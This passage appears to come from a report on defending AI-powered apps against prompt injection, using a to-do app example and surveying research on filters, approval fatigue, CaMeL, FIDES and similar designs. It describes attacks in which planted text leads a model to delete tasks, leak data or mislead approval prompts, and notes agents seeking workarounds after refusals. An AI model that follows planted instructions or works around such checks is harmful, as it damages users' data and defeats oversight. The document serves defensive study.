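Other errors make real cases seem more common than they are. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 studies and incidents. Most are researchers' demonstrations, including the calendar invitations that Nassi and colleagues sent to their own accounts, yet the paper describes many of these demonstrations as documented attacks. It also dates the first real financial loss to November 2024, when someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000, but Freysa was a public game in which players paid for the chance to win the money that way.

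News reports can blur the same distinction. The headline of Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, refers to "four July attacks", which were the work of four research teams. Incident databases also contain errors. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, gives the number of companies involved as more than 50, which appears to be the number of prompts. Someone counting headlines or database entries could therefore find dozens of attacks but no user whose data had changed.

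Researchers publish their demonstrations, but a small change to one person's records may go unnoticed. The lack of confirmed cases outside the laboratory is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has used a prompt injection to wipe thousands of consumers' data, because so many people would have noticed. It is weak evidence that nobody has changed a date, an address or a saved preference.

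## Which checks inside the app limit the damage?

Suppose an injection in the hall's to-do app has worked. The user asked about urgent repairs, and the model responded with a call to delete all 200 tasks. The app's code receives this response before the database or the screen changes, so it can still prevent much of the damage.

Some checks are deterministic, meaning ordinary code enforces them every time, whatever the model wrote. Others are probabilistic and work only if a model behaves as hoped. Apple advises developers to start with deterministic checks, because their guarantees are easier to work out, and then add probabilistic ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both kinds against an automated attacker that kept revising its direct injections over campaigns of 500 rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, and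 the strongest lasted 247 to 277 rounds. A filter on the output let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks. Other output checks may not do as well, because a leak is easier for a program to recognise than a false date or an unwanted deletion.

### Valid but false

The app's code first checks the format of the response. This catches broken responses and ones that contain something the app didn't request, but it doesn't catch the call to delete 200 tasks, because that call is correctly formatted.

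*DICE* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) showed that output in a valid form guarantees little. The researchers used Jev, a commercial model that gives only typed answers, such as a yes or no, a choice from a list or a score. In one invented case, the decision was whether someone's credentials still allowed them to operate a machine. Other components turned the source record into structured data, wrote the question for Jev and interpreted its answer. The researchers changed the output of one of these components at a time, without changing Jev.

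In one study, researchers moved a credential's expiry date by up to five days in the structured data. Jev judged the altered data correctly, and the app granted all six requests it should have refused. In another, they changed the question from whether to allow the action to whether to withhold permission. The app still took "yes" as approval and wrongly approved 11 of 12 requests. They also had the app use a genuine answer about an older version of the record, and it wrongly approved all 12 requests. All the values had the right type, so a format check would not have detected any of these problems.

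The researchers then tried checks on meaning. Comparing the structured data with the source record stopped all six false dates but also rejected 3 of 36 valid records. Checking that "yes" meant approval stopped the reversed questions, and tying each answer to the current version of the record stopped the old answers. Neither of the last two checks rejected a valid case, although the researchers had corrected a fault in part of the test for valid questions. The studies were small, and the researchers altered the values themselves, so the results don't show how often an attacker could do the same.

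The to-do app could use similar checks. If the user types "dentist Tuesday at three", ordinary code can confirm that the date in the model's response is a Tuesday. When the model adds an urgent repair to tomorrow's list, the app can store a link to the original entry and show the two together. Comparing a value with its source helps only if the source is true, and the plumber's false email address would pass because it exactly matches the entry it came from.

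The app should escape (encode) the response before displaying it, so that a planted script can't run. Google recommends this for anything displayed in a web view. Escaping doesn't remove insults or false statements. Filters for offensive content address part of that problem, within the limits described earlier.

### Fewer tools and narrower rights

A tool call that passes the format check must also name a tool the app is offering for this request. In Google's example of a narrow tool, the developer of an app that can read the user's contacts writes a tool that finds one contact by name, instead of giving the model the whole address book.

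On Monday, the to-do app could give the model only the tools for listing and adding tasks. Its code would then reject the call to delete 200 tasks. An attacker could still make the model add unwanted tasks, put instructions into a private list or leave the dead lamp out of its summary.

Withholding tools can also prevent legitimate work. Wang and colleagues tested a simple version of this defence on GPT-4o with the AgentDojo benchmark. The model chose the tools for each task before it read any outside text. The success rate of the strongest fixed attack fell from 42.5 to 6.4 percent, but the share of tasks the model completed when there was no attack also fell, from 81.4 to 68.0 percent.

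The tool's own code should then check whether this user may perform this action on this record. Android Developers recommends that the services behind a tool authenticate and authorise every request rather than leave the decision to the model. The code should take the user's identity from the signed-in session, because if the model supplies it as an argument, an attacker can claim to be someone else. Such a check would have stopped customers of Tenable's travel agent from reading each other's card details.

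Limiting the assistant to the user's own rights wouldn't protect the hall's tasks, because the user is allowed to delete them. But the developer can give the assistant fewer rights than the user. The only deletion the user normally asks for is Friday's request to clear out finished tasks, so the code behind the delete tool could block the removal of any task that isn't marked as finished. The model has no tool for marking tasks as finished, so an outsider could then destroy only the records of completed work. That could still be a nuisance if one of them is the proof of a boiler service.

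The code can also limit how many tasks the model may delete. With a limit of ten per request, Monday's attack would delete ten tasks. But the planted entry would stay on the Repairs list and might work again the next time the user asked about repairs, so the app also needs a daily limit. At ten deletions a day, the attacker would need 20 days to delete every task, and the user would probably notice before then. When a legitimate clear-out exceeds the limit, the app can ask the user whether to continue.

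Refused calls are also worth counting, because without a limit a manipulated model could keep trying to find a gap in the rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding assistant stops and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

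All these checks are deterministic, but they enforce only the rules the developer thought of. For example, the call that shares Repairs with the plumber's false address would pass all of them.

### Apple's checkpoints

Apple's Foundation Models framework lets developers run their own code, in a callback named "onToolCall", after the model produces a tool call and before the tool runs. If this code raises an error, the tool doesn't run. In Apple's example, the callback asks the user to confirm before the assistant orders tea. Because the callback runs for every tool call, a developer can also use it to enforce the list of permitted tools and the limits on deletions.

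Apple's sample code checks whether the call is for the tea-ordering tool and lets all other calls through. This is fine for a demonstration, but a developer who later adds a risky tool has to remember to add it to the check. A safer check would list the tools that may run without confirmation, and require confirmation for all others or refuse them.

Another callback, "historyTransform", runs each time before the framework sends the transcript to the model. It can put tags around text from an untrusted source, which Apple calls spotlighting, or replace personal details with a placeholder. The changes last for only one round of the agent loop, so the callback normally has to repeat them in the next.

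When Siri calls an app, the operating system decides whether to ask for confirmation. Each of Apple's schemas includes information about an action's side effects, and Apple considers it riskier to delete data, send it elsewhere or change shared content. The current situation also affects the risk. If the risk is high, the system asks the user to confirm, and the action doesn't run if the user declines. An app that adopts a schema gets this protection automatically, but Apple doesn't explain exactly how the system calculates the risk, so a developer can't be sure that Siri will ask before deleting a task. Apple describes the risk information only for schemas, so developers of custom actions, which Siri AI can now use in preview, would be wise to add their own confirmation.

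Siri also works on a locked phone. Someone who picks up the hall user's phone could ask Siri to delete tasks, so Apple lets developers require the user to unlock the device before an action runs. Each schema has its own default rule, which a developer can make stricter. The app won't build if the developer weakens the rule.

| Apple's mechanism | What ordinary code guarantees | What remains uncertain |
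|---|---|---|
| Callback before a tool call | The developer's check runs first and can stop the tool | Whether the rule is right, or whether the user notices a bad call |
| Redaction | The model doesn't receive the text that the code removed | Whether the code found all the sensitive text |
| Marking untrusted text | The tags are in the prompt | Whether the model treats the text inside them differently |
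| Confirmation based on risk | An action that the user declines doesn't run | Whether the system asks, and whether the user notices a bad call |
| Authentication on the lock screen | The action doesn't run until someone unlocks the device | What happens after that |

Apple describes marking as probabilistic, because an attacker can write text that counteracts the tags. Redaction protects private data from leaking but doesn't prevent deletions, and it can interfere with the user's request. If the callback removed every email address from the Repairs entries, it would keep the plumber's real address from reaching the model along with the outsider's false one.

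Android Developers also recommends that apps ask the user for confirmation before deleting data, buying something, sending a message or changing an important setting. Its guides do not label the measures they recommend, including the confirmation dialog, as deterministic or probabilistic.

### Do people read what they approve?

Asking the user to confirm a change only helps if the user notices a problem. The best measurements of this come from coding assistants, which ask for permission much more often than a to-do app would.

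Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure from the company was 93 percent. Most of the requests are for safe commands, so neither figure proves that users are careless. Whether people refuse a dangerous command is a better test. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks, and at some point the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

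The testers refused only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. They were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and may have been less careful than usual, but even if they had refused twice as many, most would still have got through. Anthropic also had a reason to publish this result, because it was making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a classifier replaces most permission requests, and it blocked 89 percent of the same commands. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had wanted, the classifier missed 17 percent. Anthropic says the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes actions.

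*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend in code review. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on individual lines. Their approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so they hadn't become more lenient in general. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same, so the work hadn't obviously become easier. Some reviewers may have learned that an agent was reliable, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were also looking less closely.

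*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that users who repeatedly approve requests may do so out of habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with the work more than out of trust. Some users stop reading requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A few reports belong to both groups. The study covers only cases in which something went wrong, so it can't show how often careful users prevented damage.

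Users who turn off approval requests don't always stop paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have found it easier to watch the work as a whole than to judge each command. The paper also cites research on older kinds of permission prompts, which people often misunderstood even when the prompt was on the screen.

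Google's advice on this is not entirely consistent. Its Android guides tell developers to always ask for approval before risky actions. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, August 2026) quotes a warning from Ashwini Rao, head of the company Eydle, that consent fatigue becomes far worse when an agent carries out many steps. Kleidermacher and Liderman, who run Android security at Google, were opposing European Union rules that would give other companies' AI agents deeper access to Android phones, so they had an interest in arguing for safeguards that Google controls. Rao's point still agrees with the measurements.

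A classifier like Anthropic's might be able to approve routine actions in the to-do app. It receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the text that tools return, so text planted there can't influence it directly. On Monday, it would compare a question about urgent repairs with a call to delete 200 tasks, an obvious mismatch. It would be less useful when the model shares the list with the wrong address, because the user asked to share the list but never gave an address, and Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can't tell where the model got such a value.

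### A request that misdescribes the action

A careful user can also approve the wrong action if the request is misleading. In many coding assistants, the agent writes the description the user sees. Weng (2026) explains in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that an attacker who controls the agent can therefore make it describe a harmless action while it runs a different one. The companies that received reports of this attack treated it as outside the threats they defend against.

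Weng proposes that a separate, trusted program should write the description from the action itself. The approval should apply to that exact action, so the agent can't swap it for another afterwards. If the program can't work out what an action does, it should tell the user so instead of presenting the action as safe.

This is difficult for a coding assistant, because a short command can start a long script. Weng's prototype let 10.0 percent of 1,330 known abuses of ordinary programs through without a warning. It also marked 87.0 percent of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect, and a user who received that many warnings would soon stop reading them. Setting the prototype to trust more programs would reduce the warnings but let more abuses through. The prototype also relies on the agent having no other way to act, but does not enforce this.

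The to-do app has an easier job because it has only four tools with simple arguments. Its code can count the task numbers in the call, look up their lists and ask, "Delete 200 tasks from all your lists?" Showing the user's original request beside this question would make Monday's attack hard to miss. The app should put the number first and keep any task titles short, since an outsider may have written some of them. If the model changes the call after the user approves it, the app should ask again.

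When the app asks the user to confirm sharing Repairs with the plumber, the request has to show the full email address. It could also show that the address comes from an entry that anyone with the link could have written. The user could then call the plumber to check. A request that only read "Share Repairs with the plumber?" would give them no reason to.

### Keeping confirmation for rare actions

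To limit fatigue, an app could ask users to approve only rare actions that it can't reverse. The hall's user might then see one request a week, whereas Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds a day.

Some evidence suggests that asking users for approval less often helps. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 percent of its requests to run a command. They evidently read the plans, although many of the rejections may have been about a plan's quality rather than its safety. But even early in a session, about 83 percent of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. The user also has to understand the request and care about the result. A person who might lose their own tasks has more reason to read the request than a paid tester working with a stranger's code, but nobody seems to have tested this in an ordinary consumer app.

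Before deciding which actions need confirmation, a developer can make as many as possible reversible. The to-do app's delete tool could move tasks to a bin for 30 days. If the model has no tool for emptying the bin, the user can recover from Monday's attack by pressing "restore". The app can also keep the old value whenever a date or title changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether the user can reverse an action, so that people can save their attention for the actions they can't reverse.

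Sharing a list isn't fully reversible, because the outsider may copy it before the user withdraws access. Sent messages and payments aren't fully reversible either. In the to-do app, the share-list tool therefore needs confirmation most. The delete tool may not need it once the app has a bin, unless the model exceeds the limit on deletions. Adding a task is easy to reverse, but the task's title can carry instructions into a later request. The app can let the model add tasks without confirmation and still mark any it wrote after reading Repairs as untrusted.

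Undo works only if the user finds out in time what happened. After each request, the app should list the changes it made, such as "2 tasks added, 200 tasks moved to the bin". The app's own code has to write this list, because a manipulated model could leave the deletions out of its reply. For later investigation, the app also needs a log of each tool call with its arguments, the old values, the user's request and the outside text that was in the prompt. The model should not be able to edit this log.

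A busy user may not read the list of changes, though, and could miss a small one, such as a different month for the boiler inspection.

### Tags and warnings

The checks above act on the response. A developer can also change the untrusted text before the model reads it, to try to get a better response.

For Android apps, Google recommends putting outside content between delimiters, such as a pair of tags, and telling the model to analyse the content and ignore any commands in it. The app should escape any tag characters in the content so that planted text can't end the marked section early. The escaping works the same way every time, but the model may still follow a planted command. Google's claim that clearly marking external data as untrusted and processing it accordingly "prevents" indirect prompt injection is therefore too strong for this method.

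Wang and colleagues found that delimiters and an instruction reduced the success rate of the strongest fixed attack on GPT-4o from 42.5 to 30.9 percent in the AgentDojo benchmark. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed also fell, from 81.4 to 77.3 percent. On a small Llama model in another benchmark, the stronger of two attacks succeeded 37.8 percent of the time without delimiters and 38.5 percent with them. An attacker who knew about the defence and could revise the attack succeeded 99 percent of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 100 percent without it.

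A warning in the prompt also had mixed results. In the same second benchmark, when a message openly told GPT-4o to ignore earlier instructions, the warning cut the attack's success rate from 38.6 to 1.6 percent. When the message made a plain request without that phrase, the rate fell only from 34.4 to 28.6 percent. The warning may have helped mostly when the message was easy to recognise as an attack. Warnings can work better with newer models, as a short one did in Reflection AI's tests, but those tests also used one fixed message.

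*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared seven defences, including marking, on a small Qwen model. The strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on average. When the attacker could revise the text after each result, the average rose to 41.8 percent.

Tags and a warning take only a few lines of code, so they are usually worth adding. In the to-do app, they might stop some attacks through the Repairs list from producing a bad call, but the app still needs the limit on deletions and the confirmation before sharing.

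### A filter for untrusted text

DataFilter, a defence by Wang and colleagues, is a small language model that filters untrusted text before the main model reads it. It receives the text along with the user's request and removes anything that looks like a planted instruction. The researchers took about 19,000 ordinary examples, planted an instruction from one example in the data of another, and trained the filter to return the original data. They also included clean examples so that it would learn when to change nothing.

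The filter needs the user's request because many harmless sentences are commands. An early version that didn't receive the request stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, but it did so by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, including legitimate content. In a to-do app, it would delete tasks the user wants to see, such as "Replace the lamp over the fire exit".

The finished filter cut the success rate of the strongest fixed attack on GPT-4o from 42.5 percent to zero, and none of the four attacks succeeded more than 1.2 percent of the time. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by only two percentage points. Wang and colleagues estimated that the filter added less than 0.6 seconds and a twentieth of a cent to each task. But an attacker who knew the defence and could revise the text still succeeded 83 percent of the time.

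Later researchers found it less effective and more costly. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a small Qwen model on 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions and summarising documents. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested it on newer models and counted an attack as successful if any of three versions worked.

| Test | Attack success without and with DataFilter | Usefulness without and with DataFilter |
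|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: AgentDojo, GPT-4o, strongest fixed attack | 42.5% → 0.0% | 81.4% → 79.4% |
| Geng and colleagues: combination of known tricks | 72% → 22% | 74% → 63% |
| Geng and colleagues: plain request | 56% → 37% | 74% → 63% |
| Geng and colleagues: attack revised after each failure | 99% → 58% | 74% → 63% |
| *Render Before Reading*: GPT-5.4 | 87.5% → 12.5% | 99% → 87% |
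| *Render Before Reading*: GPT-5.4 mini | 82.1% → 32.1% | 98% → 88% |

The usefulness scores from Geng and colleagues are for runs without an attack. Their text gives attack rates of 52 and 51 percent for their first two attacks, but these are DataFilter's usefulness scores under attack, apparently copied from the wrong column. *Render Before Reading* proposes a rival defence, which did better in the paper's own comparison, and the paper didn't tailor the attacks to each defence.

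DataFilter works better on some tasks than on others. When Geng and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 42 to 8 percent and the model completed more of the users' tasks. On AgentDyn, another benchmark for agents, the attack success rate fell from 40 to 3 percent, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 56 to 25 percent. In a test that required finding the right passage in a long text, usefulness fell from 100 to 34 percent even without an attack. A developer would therefore have to test the filter on the app's own text, which for the hall means checking whether it leaves ordinary repair reports intact.

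Geng and colleagues also planted false information in documents that a model used to answer questions, which is the same kind of attack as the plumber's false email address. The attack succeeded 81 percent of the time without a defence and 78 percent with DataFilter. Most of the other defences they tested did little better.

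## Can an app be built so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions?

With only filters and warnings, a model still reads untrusted text before choosing what to do, so an attacker can keep looking for text that works. For many requests, a developer can build the app so that its actions don't depend on that text. This protection holds even if the text misleads the model. However, an app built this way usually completes fewer tasks, and it can still display false or rude text.

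Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. Developers can fix the sequence of actions before any model reads the text. They can also have the app record where each value came from and refuse actions that depend on untrusted values.

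### Separating planning from reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. Its opening example is a request to update a to-do list from an email. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the app stores the summary under a name. The privileged model can use that name to have the app display the summary, without reading the summary itself.

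This division fixes which actions the app takes, but not the values used in them. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address and send the document. But an attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, like the false address for the hall's plumber.

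### Monday's request in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to close this gap (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). CaMeL combines the two models with rules about where values come from (Willison, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

The privileged model first turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of the Python language. For Monday's request to check Repairs and put anything urgent on tomorrow's list, the program might be:

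```
entries = list_tasks("Repairs")
urgent = ask_reader("List the titles of urgent repairs", entries)
for title in urgent:
    add_task(title, "Tomorrow", "Tuesday")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It fetches the entries and passes them to the quarantined model ("ask_reader" here), which must answer in a specified form, such as a list of titles. The privileged model receives neither the entries nor the titles.

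The interpreter also tags each value with its source and with who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules as Python functions that use these tags. Before a tool runs, the function examines the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A value made from other values inherits their tags, so the titles count as untrusted because the entries do.

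Suppose the entry about the loose door handle contains an instruction to delete all 200 tasks. The quarantined model might try to follow it, but it has no tools, and the program contains no call to the delete tool. The privileged model finished writing the program before the app opened the Repairs list, so the entry can't add that call.

The attacker can still influence anything the program takes from the entries. The quarantined model might leave out the dead lamp or return an insulting title, which the app would save to tomorrow's list and display. It might also return 300 titles, and the program would add a task for each unless a rule limited the number.

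A request with a condition gives the attacker more influence. If the user asks the assistant to clear Repairs once everything on it is fixed, the program has to contain a deletion, and a false "yes" from the quarantined model would trigger it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Untrusted data can choose only among the paths already in the program.

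When the program shares the list, the plumber's false address carries a tag showing that it came from Repairs. A rule can block any address with that tag, or have the app ask the user first and show where the address came from. But the rule treats the real address and the false one the same way, because both came from the same list.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. If the user pastes a cleaning rota containing planted instructions into the request, the privileged model reads those instructions while it writes the program. A hostile router could also change the program on its way back to the app.

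### What happened when others tested CaMeL

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models against an attacker that revised its text over six rounds. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also prevented the app from completing more ordinary tasks than any other defence did.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks that required several agents to work together. Using CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

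Some of this loss occurs because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for tool results it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a result before deciding how to use it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a precise description of what each tool returns. The to-do app has only four tools, so it would need little of this documentation.

The security test ran 949 attacks on each model, with AgentDojo's tools divided among several agents. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent succeeded with it. The test used no rules about data, so this reduction came from fixing the actions in advance.

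Every attack that still succeeded did so when one agent passed text to another. In a demonstration, one agent fetched details of job applicants from a database and another sent a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent included it with the summary in its request to the sending agent, without reading it. Although each agent had CaMeL, the sending agent's privileged model treated the whole request, including the untrusted text, as coming from its user. It wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

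Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, so that the receiving agent's privileged model gets only the instructions. No attack succeeded after this change, but performance on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average. A to-do app that accepts requests in ordinary language from another company's assistant could have the same weakness. If the assistant copies a stranger's text into the request, the app's planning model would treat that text as the user's.

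Developers who borrow CaMeL's design without its interpreter and tags may get no measurable protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control that worked at the level of the command line, using 200 combinations of attack and task for each of five models. The control did not measurably reduce the attack success rate, though the paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation of CaMeL.

### Tracking values while the agent works

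*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that keeps the ordinary agent loop and doesn't need a complete program in advance. FIDES replaces untrusted values with variable names. The main model can pass a variable to a tool or to a quarantined model without reading its value. If the main model does read the value, the app treats everything that follows as influenced by untrusted text, and the app's rules can block risky tools.

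In the AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without rules. With the rules on, the benchmark recorded three successes, but the researchers examined them and judged that none was a real injection. One category they excluded was attacks that changed text without changing the agent's actions or leaking private data. In an app that displays summaries, an attacker might only want to change the text.

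*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system of the same name that also keeps sensitive data away from the main model. The model sees a reference number and a short summary made by ordinary code. When it proposes an action, a policy engine approves or refuses the complete request, and a separate program executes only the exact request approved. For example, the program refuses to send a message if the recipient changes after approval. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that an overly broad rule can still allow an action on the wrong record.

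*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to check each tool call the main model proposes. The second model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a short record of earlier calls, but not the outside text itself. It checks whether the tool suits the app, whether the call serves the user's request, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. If a call fails a check, the main model gets an explanation and one chance to correct it.

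| System and main model | Attack success without and with it | Ordinary tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES with rules, GPT-4o: office tasks | 152 → 0 attacks across all four AgentDojo apps | 75.0% → 59.0% |
| FIDES with rules, GPT-4o: Slack tasks | Included above | 93.3% → 47.6% |
| SecureClaw, GPT-4o mini | 31.5% → 0.6% | 70.1% → 60.8% |
| AgentVisor, GPT-4o: strongest fixed attack | 45.1% → 0.7% | 85.0% → 85.0% |

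These tests used different models and attacks, so readers can't use the table to rank the systems. AgentVisor's main reported results, which include tests of direct injection, are an attack success rate of 0.65 percent and an average drop of 1.45 percentage points in task completion. In AgentDojo, it increased the average time per task from 6.5 to 9.1 seconds, and to 11.3 seconds during attacks.

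AgentVisor loses the fewest tasks but offers the weakest guarantee. Its auditor is a model and can make mistakes. The auditor also reads arguments that the main model may have written under an attacker's influence, and the app runs a corrected call without checking it again. Ying and colleagues tried attacks that told the auditor to ignore its security check, and none succeeded. They didn't test an attacker who revised the text after each failure.

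### Six ways to restrict an app

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable safety guarantees while it depends on current language models. They recommend building agents for specific tasks, since these agents need less freedom, and describe six designs for them.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside text, but the model can't act on what it finds |
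| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make their own document produce a false answer |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads without tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
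| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The app removes the user's request before the model writes its final answer | Influence the steps before the app removes the request |

The last design mainly protects against users who attack the app themselves. In the example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds instructions telling the chatbot to offer a large discount. The app turns the request into a database query, then deletes the request from the prompt before the model presents the offers.

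The to-do app could combine CaMeL with the map-reduce design. Each entry on the Repairs list would go to a separate quarantined model, which would answer only whether that entry was urgent. The entry about the door handle could still contain a false claim of urgency, but that claim couldn't hide the dead lamp, because the model judging the lamp entry would never see it. Ordinary code would copy the titles of urgent entries to tomorrow's list, so a stranger's insult in a title could still end up there.

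### When the document has to decide

Fixing the actions in advance works badly when the user wants the app to do whatever a document says. Someone might ask an assistant to complete everything on a to-do list, and the assistant can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states that separating the two models does not solve the problem when untrusted text specifies the required sequence of actions.

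Requests that leave the action to outside text are also the easiest for attackers to exploit. When Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini without a defence, their fixed attack succeeded 87.5 percent of the time on these requests, compared with 43.3 and 63.9 percent on more precise ones.

Such requests are much more common in some apps than in others. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent had to see a tool's result to choose its next step or final answer. The agent needed to see a result in about 43 percent of the Slack tasks and 44 percent of the banking tasks, but only 5 percent of the office tasks.

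Their remedy is to let the quarantined model pass a restricted answer to the main model. If the user wants a calendar event for any meeting that an email requests, the quarantined model answers only yes or no to whether the email requests one, which leaves no room for new instructions. The main model can then plan the event. The quarantined model can also choose from a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding the email.

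This makes more tasks possible but lets untrusted text influence the action again, within limits. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that systems that track information often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers need to examine these exceptions. In the to-do app, a stranger's entry could safely determine whether the app adds a task, since the user can easily remove it, but it shouldn't determine whether the app deletes the private lists, even through a single yes or no.

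### Writing the rules

Someone has to decide which values each tool may accept and keep those rules up to date. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this work in a passage that Willison quotes, and they also warn that approval requests can tire users. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds security rules hard to write, and he is nervous about any system that leaves them to ordinary users.

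The developer of a narrow app can write most of them in advance. The to-do app needs only a few:

- Listing tasks is always allowed.
- Adding a task is allowed with an untrusted title, up to a daily limit, and the app saves the title's tag with the task.
- Deleting is allowed only if the user or the app's own record of finished tasks determined the task numbers.
- Sharing is allowed if the user typed the address; otherwise the app asks.

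A stricter rule could also stop the app from adding untrusted titles. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring trusted arguments where a false value would matter. But then the app couldn't complete Monday's request without asking the user, because every title on Repairs comes from a list that anyone with the link can edit. The developer has to choose between accepting some false titles and losing a useful feature.

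CaMeL checks its rules as the program runs, so it may refuse a call after earlier calls have changed the data. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the whole program before any tool runs. A developer could use it to require the app to save a copy of a task before deleting it. If the program breaks this rule, CaMeLoT describes the steps that lead to the violation, and the privileged model tries to write a corrected one. CaMeLoT can also propose requirements from the user's request, though it relies on a model for this. Nikolaou and colleagues warn that CaMeLoT can reject some safe programs because it treats loops cautiously.

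None of these rules makes displayed text safe. The app can follow every rule about tools and still show an empty summary or a false claim about the boiler. It can use the tags to label text that came from strangers, but the user still has to judge whether that text is true.

### A released version

According to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, no mainstream software for running agents had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM design when the article appeared. Microsoft has since made related protections available through FIDES, which it announced in May 2026 as an experimental option in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents.

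Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an example agent that reads problem reports on GitHub. The developer labels the reports as untrusted and sets the file-writing tool to reject untrusted input. If a planted instruction leads the model to call that tool, the framework blocks the call or asks a person to approve it. Another rule prevents the agent from posting private files in a public comment. By default, the framework also hides untrusted text from the main model and gives it to a quarantined model without tools, which requires another model call.

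Microsoft says that once untrusted text enters the conversation, the framework normally treats the rest of the run as untrusted, so it may block harmless actions. Microsoft also says that approval requests give the user only limited information about why a call needs permission.

The developer has to label the tools, and the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the hall's developer forgot to label the tool that lists tasks, a stranger's entry on Repairs would count as trusted, and the rule against untrusted input would not stop the deletion.
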